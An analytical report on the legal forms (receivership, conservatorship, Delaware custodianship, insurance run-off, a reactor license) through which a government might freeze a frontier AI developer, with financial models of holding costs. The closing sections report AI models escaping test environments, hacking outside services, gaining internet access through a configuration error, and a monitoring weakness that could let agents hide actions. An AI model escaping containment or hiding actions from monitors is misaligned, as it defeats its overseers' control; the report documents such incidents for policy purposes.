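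Monthly costs, which are net of income, might vary the most. A developer that kept its paid service running could have very low costs or even a surplus, while one that stopped the service but still had to pay for all its computing would have very high costs. Anthropic's commitments of $70.7 billion for one year come to almost $6 billion a month. Anthropic is bigger than the example firm, but if the example firm's costs were that high, holding it would be worth less than selling it within four months. The power to repudiate computing contracts could therefore matter as much as the chance of a restart.

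### How fast a frozen developer would lose value

No frontier developer has gone through a long freeze, so nobody has measured how quickly one would lose value. The rate at which new models overtake old ones gives a rough idea of how quickly its weights would fall behind. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models in turn held the highest score, for a median of about seven weeks each.

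A model keeps most of its value when it loses first place. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Sometimes the new leader comes from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini in December 2024. A frozen developer couldn't release a successor, so its best model would fall further behind. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a frozen model would be about 7 points behind after six months.

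The price of frozen weights would also depend on what buyers could get for free. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that from January through May 2026, the best of these open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, a gap similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Once an open model matched the frozen one, few buyers would pay much for the frozen weights.

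Four months may be too short an estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI's test resolves statistical uncertainty in favor of open models, and a stricter version puts the lag at six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies sometimes don't release their best models.

A frozen developer would still have its staff, code and customers, which might lose value more slowly than the weights. Suppose these make up half of the example firm's value and shrink by 3 percent a month, while the weights make up the other half and lose half their value every four months, the time open models take to catch up. The whole firm would lose about 8 percent a month over the first six months. Anthropic's heavy reliance on sales of models less than six months old also suggests rapid decay, though many of its customers presumably moved from one Claude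 model to the next.

If a freeze covered every American developer, the weights would probably keep their value longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Using seven months instead of four gives a decay rate of about 6 percent for the whole firm. The rate could be lower if Chinese developers learn partly from new American models, because a freeze would leave them less to copy.

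The next table applies several decay rates to the example firm and leaves its other figures unchanged.

| Monthly decay | Time to lose half the value | Value of holding for 6 months | Value of holding for 12 months | When holding becomes worth less than selling now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 34 months | $56.0 billion | $42.9 billion | Between months 13 and 14 |
| 5 percent | 14 months | $45.5 billion | $25.8 billion | Between months 7 and 8 |
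| 10 percent | 7 months | $31.2 billion | $7.8 billion | Between months 4 and 5 |
| 16 percent | 4 months | $18.6 billion | −$3.4 billion | Between months 2 and 3 |

A rate of 5 percent is reasonable for a freeze on the whole American industry but probably too low for a freeze on one developer, so a custodian would have less time if the government stopped only one company. In either case, staff departures could speed up the decay, because an engineer who expects to be idle for a year has good reason to look for another job.

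### Who loses while the custodian waits

The example firm's creditors and owners would disagree about waiting even if it increased the total value. Suppose the firm owes its creditors $40 billion, and the custodian pays the holding costs first. If the custodian sells now, the creditors are repaid in full and the owners get nothing.

| Custodian's choice | Creditors expect | Owners expect | Total |
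|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $40.0 billion | $0 | $40.0 billion |
| Hold for 6 months | $31.7 billion | $13.8 billion | $45.5 billion |
| Hold for 12 months | $24.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $25.8 billion |

Waiting six months adds $5.5 billion in total, but the creditors expect to lose $8.3 billion. They can't get back more than they are owed if the firm restarts, and they bear the shortfall if it doesn't. The owners have nothing left to lose, so they would favor waiting. If the firm had no debts, the owners would bear the whole cost of a long freeze.

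These figures assume the freeze. Without it, the example firm would be worth $100 billion, so the owners of a healthy developer would lose heavily whether the custodian held the firm or sold it.

The formula also includes only the claimants' money. Holding the example firm for 12 months leaves them $14.2 billion worse off than an immediate sale would. But if the sale would put the weights back into use and create a 1 percent chance of an accident costing the public $2 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $20 billion, and waiting would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The 1 percent is invented, and people would argue at length about the figure in a real case.

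A freeze can therefore be good policy but a bad deal for the people whose money is in the firm. If creditors have to pay for the freeze, they will press for a quick sale, even to a buyer who wants to resume the dangerous work. The government could pay the monthly holding costs, which would total $12 billion in the 12-month example, but creditors would still expect to recover $9.2 billion less than from an immediate sale because the firm would keep losing value during the freeze.

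## Legal forms that hold a business without running it fully or selling it

A custodian needs legal authority to keep a developer idle for six months, and the bank statutes supply only part of it. Other arrangements under American law come closer to a standstill, including court receiverships, custodianships of deadlocked companies, temporary successors to failed banks, insurers that have stopped selling policies, and nuclear reactors that their owners may keep but not run.

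### A court receiver who holds disputed property

A judge can appoint a receiver to look after property while the court decides who should have it. Suppose two partners are fighting over a cellar of wine, and one of them has started selling bottles. The judge can order both to hand the keys to a neutral receiver, who keeps the cellar cool, pays the insurance and sells nothing without permission.

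The receiver's powers come from the judge's order, so the mandate can be as narrow as the judge likes. An order might allow the receiver only to guard the property, or it might allow the receiver to run a business and sell it. Federal law leaves most of this to the courts. Rule 66 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure mainly requires federal courts to follow their historical practice or local rules.

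The costs of a receivership usually come out of the property itself. If there is no cash, the judge can let the receiver borrow against the assets, as railroad receivers did. No statute sets a general time limit, so a receivership can last as long as the lawsuit and its appeals.

In theory, this form could meet every requirement of a freeze. A judge could forbid new training runs, put the weights under the receiver's control, and let the receiver pay key staff to stay. The judge would also supervise the receiver throughout, a stronger check than the owners of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have had on their conservator.

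A receivership requires a lawsuit. In *Gordon v. Washington* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should appoint a receiver only as a means to some other legitimate end. A government that wanted a developer to stop would therefore first need a legal claim against it, such as a violation of a safety law. The Securities and Exchange Commission does this when it sues a firm for fraud and asks the judge for a receiver to protect investors' money. But if the government lost or settled its case, the reason for the receivership would disappear, even if the models were still dangerous.

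### The Delaware custodian

Under section 226 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a custodian has all the powers of a receiver but must continue the company's business and not liquidate it, unless the company has abandoned its business or the court orders otherwise (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*). This is a firmer instruction than the "may" in the FHFA's statute.

Only a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, which handles Delaware's corporate disputes, to appoint a custodian. *Delaware Custodians* (2022), a guide by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, explains two of the grounds, both of which a solvent company can meet. One is that the stockholders are too divided to elect directors. The other is that the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable injury and the stockholders can't break the deadlock.

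Danger to the public is not a ground for a court appointment. A federal agency could become a stockholder by buying one share of a listed developer, but it would still have to wait for a deadlock. This legal form might be more useful if a board split evenly over whether to halt a dangerous model. The court could then appoint someone to cast the deciding vote, provided the split was harming the business.

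The court can limit a custodian's authority and term. *Delaware Chancery Court Appoints Custodian for Deadlocked Corporation* (Pileggi, 2009) describes a case in which the court limited both for a company that two brothers owned equally.

A court can also go further and order a company sold. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015) covers the dispute between Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, who founded the translation company TransPerfect and could no longer work together. The company was solvent and profitable, but Chancellor Andre Bouchard ordered its sale, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld him in 2017. The ban on liquidation therefore protects a company only until a judge decides that a sale is better, although TransPerfect was to be sold whole rather than in pieces.

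The exception for abandoned businesses could also cause trouble in a long freeze. It covers a company that has abandoned its business and failed to dissolve, liquidate or distribute its assets within a reasonable time. Vice Chancellor Laster considered a request under this clause for Forum Mobile, a defunct company whose only value was that its shares could still trade. A frozen developer with secure weights and a paid staff would be very different from Forum Mobile, but after several idle years, a stockholder who wanted to cash out might argue that the developer had abandoned its business too. The developer would answer that the government had stopped it from operating.

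The law covers several leading developers. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta were both Delaware corporations when they filed their annual reports for 2024. By contrast, xAI started as a Nevada corporation. The form is much better suited to a company that does little besides AI, because a custodian of Alphabet or Meta would take charge of a search engine or a set of social networks along with the AI laboratory.

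Section 226 does little to support a freeze without a special court order. The custodian's normal duty is to continue the business, which would include the research, and the section does not require tighter security for particular assets. The company normally pays the custodian's bills, and the appointment lasts until the court ends it.

### Successor entities and their deadlines

When the FDIC closes a bank as receiver, it can charter a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over the deposits and whatever else is worth keeping. The old shareholders' claims and the unwanted debts stay with the closed bank. Federal law lets a bridge bank operate for two years, and the FDIC can add up to three more, one year at a time, though it seldom needs that long. In March 2023 the FDIC moved Silicon Valley Bank's business into a bridge bank and had a buyer for most of it about two weeks later.

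The FHFA's limited-life entities have the same deadlines. Several provisions of section 4617 of the U.S. Code would help one survive a quiet period:

- The receiver can transfer assets at any time, so it doesn't have to decide on the first day what the successor needs.
- The successor must keep its funds in cash, in obligations that the United States has issued or guaranteed, or on deposit with the FHFA or a Federal Reserve bank.
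- It pays no federal, state or local taxes.
- The FHFA can give it any other temporary function consistent with the section.

Fannie Mae's successor must operate in accordance with the company's charter, so it would be hard to defend reading the last power as permission to hold the business and do nothing with it. A successor to an AI developer would have no such charter unless Congress wrote one.

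If the FHFA avoids the deadline by selling at least 80 percent of the successor's stock, it must sell the rest within a year, or within three if the Director thinks the extra time would serve the public interest. But the statute doesn't require the FHFA to start selling stock in a successor to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so the agency could let the deadline pass and close the company. The right to close a company without selling it would be valuable to a government that decided after five years that a set of model weights was too dangerous for any owner.

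A successor mostly funds itself from the assets it receives. For banks, the FDIC's insurance fund can also supply money to keep the business running, but section 1821 of the U.S. Code generally forbids using that fund to benefit the failed bank's shareholders.

In 1989, regulators often put a thrift into receivership and moved its business to a newly chartered thrift under a conservator. They did this with Midwest Federal in Minneapolis, and the FDIC did the same with IndyMac in 2008. The receivership dealt with the old shareholders, lawsuits and unwanted debts, which left the conservator a cleaner business to run.

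The pairing has an advantage over a bridge bank because a conservator could in principle keep the new firm for longer than five years. However, regulators used the pairing to prepare a sale.

Both kinds of successor would keep the working parts of a developer together under new managers, who could control access to the weights. Neither has to stop research. Both begin by transferring the business from its owners, who could demand compensation if the developer was solvent.

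Section 1821 also discourages long freezes on people's savings. If a state official has held an insured state bank for 15 consecutive days and at least one depositor still can't withdraw insured money, the FDIC may appoint itself conservator or receiver, provided one of the usual grounds for an appointment exists. The FDIC can use this power to end a freeze but doesn't have to.

### Insurance rehabilitation and run-off

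In run-off, an insurer stops selling policies but keeps paying claims on those it has already sold. A solvent insurer may choose this because a line of business is no longer profitable, and a state official may impose it on a troubled insurer.

American insurers can't use the Bankruptcy Code, so state insurance commissioners deal with their failures. In rehabilitation, a state court lets the commissioner take possession of the insurer, run its business and try to remove the cause of the trouble. If the commissioner concludes that further effort would be useless, they can ask the court for liquidation. Rehabilitation and liquidation have similar aims to conservatorship and receivership, but a judge has to approve the change from rehabilitation to liquidation.

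Run-off is the nearest thing in finance to a partial freeze. An insurer in run-off takes on no new business but honors its existing policies, paying for them from the premiums and investments those policies provide. An AI developer in run-off would keep serving its current models to its current customers but would not train or release new ones.

Rehabilitation can last for years. Pennsylvania's commissioner took over Penn Treaty, which sold insurance for nursing-home and other long-term care, in January 2009. Later that year the commissioner asked a court to order liquidation. The court refused in 2012, but the company went into liquidation in March 2017. The court's review kept a rescue possible, but none came, and policyholders spent eight years not knowing what their policies were worth.

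Wisconsin took a narrower approach with Ambac, a bond insurer. From March 2010 until 2018, the state kept only one account, containing some of Ambac's most troubled policies, in rehabilitation. A custodian can therefore take control of part of a company, at least when that part is cleanly separable. Frontier training would be harder to separate because a developer may use the same engineers and chips for research and for its paid service.

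Run-off also depends on customers staying. A 75-year-old with a long-term care policy may be unable to buy another, so they keep paying the premium. Most of an AI developer's customers could move to a rival much more easily, and if they did, the developer would lose the income that pays for the run-off.

Run-off is also a poor way to prepare for a restart. As old policies expire, the company needs fewer people, and those who design and sell new policies have nothing to do. A company can reopen after a run-off, but it usually has to rebuild much of what it let go. Insurance law works well for stopping new business and keeping promises to old customers, but a freeze requires more than that.

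### Palisades, a reactor with fuel but no permission to run

A nuclear license can let a company possess a reactor but not operate it. When an owner closes a plant, it certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it has permanently stopped operating and removed all the fuel from the reactor vessel. After the commission files those certificates, the license no longer authorizes anyone to run the reactor or put fuel back in it. The owner still has to guard the site and the used fuel.

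Palisades, in Michigan, is the first American plant to return from that status. The main sources for its history are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) and World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 20, 2022 | The owner, Entergy, shuts the plant down |
| June 10, 2022 | Workers finish removing the fuel |
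| March 13, 2023 | Holtec, which took over the plant to dismantle it, submits a plan for restarting it |
| September 28, 2023 | Holtec asks for an exemption from the ban on operating |
| July 24, 2025 | The commission grants the exemption and approves the other changes |
| August 25, 2025 | The plant returns to operating status, still without fuel in the reactor |
| Late August 2026 | Workers begin loading fuel |
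| November 30, 2026 | Holtec announces that the reactor is fully fueled and in cold shutdown |

Entergy had planned the closure of Palisades for years. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice, Entergy shut the plant 11 days early because a control rod drive seal was wearing out, and saw no point in restarting it for so short a time. Nobody was trying to preserve the plant for a restart. Palisades is therefore better evidence of what happens when a custodian has no duty to keep a restart possible than of how well a planned freeze would work.

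The rules had no ordinary way for a plant to return to operation, so Holtec needed a one-time exemption. The commission had to decide whether the ban on operating was meant to be permanent, and it found nothing in the rule's history to suggest that it was. In its view, the certificates mainly marked the date a plant entered decommissioning, so that inspections, fees and safety programs could change.

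The commission also had to approve a new operating company and four amendments to the license. It canceled six exemptions that had relaxed the owners' obligations because the plant was closed, including some that reduced its insurance and emergency plan. The exemptions made sense for a plant awaiting demolition, but Holtec had to restore everything cut under them. More than 28 months passed between Holtec's first restart plan and the approval.

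The equipment caused more trouble. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot water from the reactor and boil the clean water around them. Owners of an idle plant can fill the generators with chemically treated water to limit corrosion. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes the restart, quotes a commission engineer as saying that Palisades went without this protection for about two years, until May 2024.

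The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) confirmed that control of the idle equipment had lapsed. Inspections had found damage in 1,032 of the plant's 16,438 tubes, or about 6 percent. The committee, which advises the commission, was concerned that deferred maintenance and uncontrolled water chemistry had worsened the cracking.

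The commission's engineers later came to doubt that neglect during the idle years had caused the cracks. At a meeting in December 2025, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025), Paul Klein said that the cracks had more likely formed while the plant was still running. About six in ten of those at the tube supports were at the two lowest supports, which suggested that heat was the cause. The thickest deposits were higher up. Signals from earlier inspections also suggested that the cracking had begun before the shutdown. The staff had previously been unable to rule out some damage during the idle years.

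Holtec's workers installed almost 3,000 metal sleeves inside the tubes. About 900 covered cracks, and the rest reinforced places where cracks might appear later. They also removed thousands of pounds of deposits from the generators.

Even if the idle years did little harm to the tubes, poor control of the water meant that engineers couldn't rule out one possible cause from the start. So the advisory committee asked inspectors to watch the generators especially closely after the restart. A custodian of an AI developer would face a similar problem if it couldn't show who had used the weights or changed the code during a freeze.

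Restaffing was easier than one might expect. According to the advisory committee, many of the former reactor operators came back, and the training program regained full accreditation. But the committee credited an early start on training, and experienced operators have fewer places to work than AI engineers do.

The last stages have also been slow. A fuel assembly tipped about 30 degrees soon after loading began, and workers did not finish removing it until October 21, 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). The company had originally hoped to generate power a year earlier. On October 29, the energy secretary predicted a restart within weeks. A month later the reactor was still cold, with testing, heating and the first chain reaction still to come. That was four and a half years after the shutdown and 16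 months after the commission's approval.

The Department of Energy offered Holtec up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees, as WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) reports. The government would have to repay the lender if Holtec could not. Holtec also has a contract to sell power by March 1, 2027, which gives it a reason to hurry, but regulators decide when the plant is safe to start.

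The license meets two demands of a freeze well, since it clearly forbids the dangerous activity and keeps someone responsible for guarding the material. Fuel is also easier to secure than weights because nobody can copy it. But the license doesn't require the owner to keep the equipment ready, and the usual rules point toward demolition within 60 years. The restart became possible because a new owner, two presidential administrations and the state government all changed their minds about the plant.

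### Why Dodd-Frank offers no conservator

Congress could have created a conservator for large companies outside banking when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, but it did not. Title II of the act covers financial companies whose failure would threaten the stability of the whole financial system. The FDIC can become such a company's receiver if the Treasury secretary makes the required findings, after recommendations from the Federal Reserve and usually the FDIC. The receiver must then liquidate the company.

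The FDIC must determine that it is acting for the sake of financial stability and not to preserve the company. It must also ensure that shareholders are paid last, that unsecured creditors bear losses, and that the managers responsible for the failure leave. The receivership lasts three years, with two possible one-year extensions and further time only to finish lawsuits. A bridge company can keep useful operations going for two years, or up to five with extensions.

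The Treasury's 2009 proposal would have let the government choose between a conservator and a receiver. The act doesn't explain why it dropped that choice, so we have to infer the reasons from its stated purpose and its history. One purpose was to reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will cover the losses. If lenders expect the government to keep a big bank alive, they will lend to it at low rates and with little scrutiny.

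Politics also favored requiring liquidation. Congress was writing the law soon after the rescue of the insurer AIG and several large banks, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were drawing on the Treasury in conservatorship. Opponents said the bill would make bailouts permanent, and that charge would have been hard to rebut if the bill had let a custodian restore a failed company. In May 2010, the Senate voted 96 to 1 for an amendment by Senator Barbara Boxer that required liquidation and barred the use of taxpayers' money to prevent it.

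This objection is weaker when the government stops a healthy company to protect other people. Investors in AI developers are unlikely to take more risks in the hope of a freeze, since it would probably cost them money. The objection is stronger if the government pays the holding costs and the developer was already close to failure. A freeze might then rescue creditors who had lent carelessly, and the members of Congress who oppose bailouts of AI companies would have good reason to object.

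Title II makes an exception for failing insurers, which remain under state law and can be rehabilitated as well as liquidated. Congress was therefore willing to keep an existing rescue procedure, but not to create a federal one for Wall Street firms.

### The forms against the three demands of a freeze

No legal form meets every requirement without extra instructions. A court receivership comes closest because the judge can write those instructions, but it requires an underlying lawsuit. The entries below describe each form's usual mandate.

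| Form | Stops frontier work | Secures the assets | Keeps a restart possible and paid for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court receiver | Yes, if the judge orders it | Yes | Possibly, if the property can pay | Until the court ends it |
| Delaware custodian | No, unless the court changes the usual duty | Partly, through control of the company | Yes, while the business can pay | Until the court ends it |
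| Bridge bank or limited-life entity | Not by itself | Partly, but it normally ends in a sale or closure | Yes, for a short time | Two years, plus up to three |
| Receiver for the old firm, conservator for the new one | Not by itself | Partly, since the conservator may sell | Yes, while money lasts | None fixed for the conservatorship |
| Insurance run-off under a rehabilitator | Yes, for new business | Yes, for financial assets | Poorly, as staff and income shrink | None fixed |
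| Reactor license without permission to operate | Yes | Yes | No | Decommissioning within 60 years |
| Dodd-Frank receiver | Possible, but not required | Only until sale or closure | No, except briefly through a bridge company | Three years, plus up to two and time for lawsuits |

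## How each mandate would work on a frontier AI developer

Suppose Congress extended section 4617 of the U.S. Code to AI developers without changing its wording, and a new agency took the FHFA's place. The government then orders a freeze of the example firm, which is worth $100 billion as a business that can restart but only $40 billion in separate pieces. The firm owes creditors $40 billion and has $10 billion in cash, which neither valuation includes.

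At first the freeze covers everything, including the paid service, so the firm earns nothing while spending $1 billion a month on staff, computing, security and interest.

### Ten months under a conservator

The conservator takes over all the powers of the directors and officers, so it could stop the training runs on its first day. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could later resume from the latest one. The conservator would find it harder to justify stopping legally, because it may do what is necessary to make the firm sound and solvent and what is appropriate to carry on its business, and this firm's business is building and selling better models. If a run had already used $800 million of a $1 billion budget, a conservator thinking only of solvency would finish it.

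Who orders the freeze also matters. Under section 4617, no other agency may direct how the conservator uses its powers, so the conservator could argue that it didn't have to obey a freeze order from the Commerce Department.

Securing the weights fits a conservator's mandate much better, since a conservator may preserve the firm's assets. It can issue subpoenas to find out who has copies. It can also ask a judge to put another person's assets under the court's control, without having to show that the harm would be immediate and irreparable. That would help if a former contractor had kept a copy of the weights, although the contractor might already have made more copies.

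The conservator could pay researchers to stay and would have a good argument that keeping them preserves the business. But the researchers would have nothing to train and, under tight security, little access to the models they built. Customers would have even less reason to stay, because the service would be off. They would move their software to a rival's model, and many would not come back.

Computing is the developer's largest expense, and the conservator could repudiate the contracts for it. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, ranks a failed developer's contracts for computing and server storage just behind its data in value. If chips are scarce, a conservator that drops these contracts may have to pay far more for computing at the restart. The conservator could instead rent the idle chips to another developer, since it can transfer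 assets without anyone's consent. The rent would help pay the bills, but a rival would be using the chips to train its own model.

In the third month, a rival offers $60 billion for the whole firm. The conservator could refuse, because the statute doesn't oblige it to sell, and its duties to get the best price and treat bidders fairly apply only once it decides to sell. But the offer would repay every creditor, while the firm loses value and cash each month, so a conservator that cared about solvency would be tempted to accept. The sale would end the freeze unless the buyer accepted the same restrictions.

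If the conservator refuses, the cash lasts ten months. After another 60 days of unpaid bills, the agency has to become receiver. By then, the separate assets would sell for about $22 billion, at the earlier decay rate of 5 percent a month, and the debts would have grown to $42 billion. Creditors would recover about half of what they are owed, when they could have been sure of full repayment on the first day.

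Receivership could come much sooner, because the agency must also become receiver if the firm's assets have been worth less than its debts for 60 days. The test doesn't specify whether to value a frozen firm as a working business or as separate assets.

| Months into the freeze | Cash left | Working business plus cash | Separate assets plus cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $110.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
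| 3 | $7 billion | $92.7 billion | $41.3 billion |
| 4 | $6 billion | $87.5 billion | $38.6 billion |
| 6 | $4 billion | $77.5 billion | $33.4 billion |
| 10 | $0 | $59.9 billion | $23.9 billion |

On the lower valuation, the firm's assets fall below its $40 billion debt during the fourth month, and a receiver takes over in the sixth. On the higher valuation, its assets still exceed its debt when the cash runs out. A director who wanted the freeze to last would have good reason to choose the higher valuation, which creditors would have good reason to dispute.

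The conservator could avoid receivership by finding outside money, as the FHFA did when the Treasury supported Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Otherwise it would need revenue. A developer gets revenue from a service that customers prefer to its rivals', and it has to release new models to keep those customers. A conservator trying to preserve the firm would therefore have a stronger case each month for asking the government to lift the freeze.

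### A receiver stops the work and looks for buyers

A receiver could end the research at once, without having to show that this would help the business recover. The one likely exception is research that would add more to the sale price than it costs. If a training run needed another $50 million to finish and the finished model would add $2 billion to the sale price, the receiver's duty to get the highest net present value when it sells would favor finishing the run. A freeze order would have to forbid this expressly.

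The weights could be quite safe until a sale, because the receiver can pay for guarding them before it pays any unsecured creditor. The risk comes during the sale, when bidders would want to test the models, read the code and ask how the firm had trained them. The receiver has to ensure competition and treat bidders consistently, so it could not easily give one trusted company a private look. If four companies inspected the firm and one bought it, the other three would still have a better idea of how to build similar models. Confidentiality agreements would help only partly, because people can't forget what they have learned.

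The receiver would have little reason to keep paying researchers, since it can't sell them. It might keep a few to answer bidders' questions, and rivals could hire the rest within days. It would sell the computing contracts that buyers wanted and repudiate the others. If the order allowed the service to run, the receiver could move it to a successor entity and sell it to a company that wanted the customers.

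Assume that the example firm's $40 billion of separate assets breaks down like this:

- Chips and computing contracts: $20 billion
- Weights, code and research records: $14 billion
- Customer contracts and everything else: $6 billion

With the cash it already holds, the receiver would have $50 billion after a quick sale of everything. Before expenses, that would repay the creditors and leave $10 billion for the owners. If the receiver held back the weights, code and records, it would have only $36 billion, which would leave the creditors $4 billion short and the owners with nothing.

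Even that sacrifice would not stop the work for long, because a rival could buy the chips, hire the researchers and train a similar model. If the freeze covered every frontier developer, a sale would do less harm because the buyers could not start new training, though they could still run any models they bought. A receiver would stop the work at one firm quickly, but its mandate would then lead it to sell most of what another firm needed to continue.

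### What a buyer of model weights would get

Nobody has tested the sale of a frontier developer's weights in court. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets. The best-known recent case, Builder.ai, mostly concerned alleged fraud. Lawyers writing on the subject discuss ordinary bankruptcy, but a receiver under section 4617 would have stronger powers in some respects.

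A developer may not own everything its model depends on. Morgan Lewis lists licensed data, software and even model weights among what a debtor may only have permission to use. A company in bankruptcy can usually transfer a contract even if the contract forbids it, but courts have often made an exception for nonexclusive licenses of intellectual property. In much of the country, including Delaware and California, a debtor can't even keep such a license without the owner's consent, because courts there let it do so only if the law would also let it transfer the license to someone else. Section 4617 lets a receiver transfer any asset without consent, which would probably remove much of this difficulty.

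It is also unclear what kind of property the weights are. Copyright protects human authorship, so it may not cover content that an AI system generates alone. It may not cover weights either, since a training program calculates them. Weights fit better as trade secrets, which the Bankruptcy Code counts as intellectual property. Trade secrets lose their protection when they become public, so a receiver would have a financial reason to guard the weights, at least until it sold them.

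The training data creates further risks. As Spencer Fane explains, some data licenses let the data's owner cancel if the developer files for bankruptcy. Courts have not decided whether a model trained on that data then becomes unusable or counts as an independent asset. Copyright holders could also bring claims over data that the developer took without permission. A bankruptcy sale can shield the buyer from many claims about the developer's past conduct, but it can't excuse the buyer's own later infringement.

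These doubts would lower the price and discourage some buyers. Large rivals would probably be the most willing to take the risk, because many already face similar lawsuits and can afford to lose one. The uncertainty would therefore do little to keep the weights from the companies best able to build on them.

The developer's records could attract bidders too. Spencer Fane describes a growing market for internal messages, code discussions and human feedback as training data. During a freeze, the same records would help a team restart. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the judge may appoint a privacy ombudsman to report on a sale of personal data, though the ombudsman can't veto the sale. No equivalent official reports on whether a buyer of dangerous weights could keep them safe.

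Unlike most property, model weights can be copied by the seller. Suppose one buyer would pay $8 billion for the only copy of a model, and four buyers would each pay $3 billion for a shared right to use it. A receiver trying to maximize the proceeds would sell four copies for $12 billion, which would increase the number of holders of the weights from one to four during the freeze.

### Stopping training but keeping the service

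A narrower freeze would let the firm keep selling its existing models, much as an insurer in run-off honors its old policies. Suppose the example firm's service brings in $1.2 billion a month after the direct costs of running it. After the $1 billion of other spending, the firm would start the freeze with a surplus of $200 million a month. Its income would then fall as customers left for competitors' newer models.

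| Income lost each month | First month in deficit | Month in which the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 11 | 47 |
| 5 percent | 5 | 29 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 21 |

Even in the worst of these cases, the money lasts about twice as long as it would with the service off. The estimates assume the conservator doesn't cut costs, though it could save a great deal on training computers. But they also assume a smooth decline, and one large customer leaving in the second month could change the outcome considerably.

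A freeze on training is feasible for short periods. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some of its training while it kept working on products for customers. Training also carries different risks from serving customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* pointed out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, whereas customers use only released models.

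A conservator could probably impose the halt lawfully, at least for a while, because the firm would still be a working business. The halt would also help the firm's finances at first by cutting its computing bill, so the conservator could defend it as ordinary cost-cutting.

This defense would weaken once the service began losing money, which happens in month 5 in the middle case. From then on, the conservator would be refusing to do what was most likely to restore the firm. It could still say it was waiting for better conditions, but by the second year, with cash running down and no restart date, a judge might well stop believing that.

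The order would also have to define what it forbids. If someone found a way to make the current model help with cyberattacks, the firm might need to retrain it, and a ban on all training would leave customers with a known flaw. OpenAI handled this during its August pause by reviewing research jobs one at a time and giving priority to moving safety work into its new, more secure systems. A conservator could do the same, but would need experts who understood each job and had no incentive to approve too many.

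### Stopping the work without taking over

The government can often force a halt without appointing a conservator or receiver. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to comply by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

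The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details. The company complied, though it thought the flaw was minor. It warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

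The shutdown was temporary. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that OpenAI had also changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive.

Export controls are a crude way to impose a freeze. The order cut off American customers only because Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone. As Anthropic described it, the order restricted access to two models and did not stop the company from training others. Anthropic kept the weights, and its American researchers could presumably still use them.

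OpenAI's pauses went further, but it imposed them on itself. In July, its models escaped a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run while smaller ones continued. In September, OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on August 28.

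The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways to escape their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on October 1, with internet access blocked.

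Both pauses have ended. OpenAI itself decided which work to stop and when to restart it, and kept control of the weights throughout. Outsiders could check only some of this. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

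These episodes support using a stop order when the developer will cooperate and the halt is short. An order takes effect faster than a new management team could learn how the systems work. It is also less likely than a takeover to require compensation, if courts follow the gold-mine case. If the government doubted the developer was obeying, it could send inspectors to check the computing logs, which would still be much less disruptive than replacing the managers.

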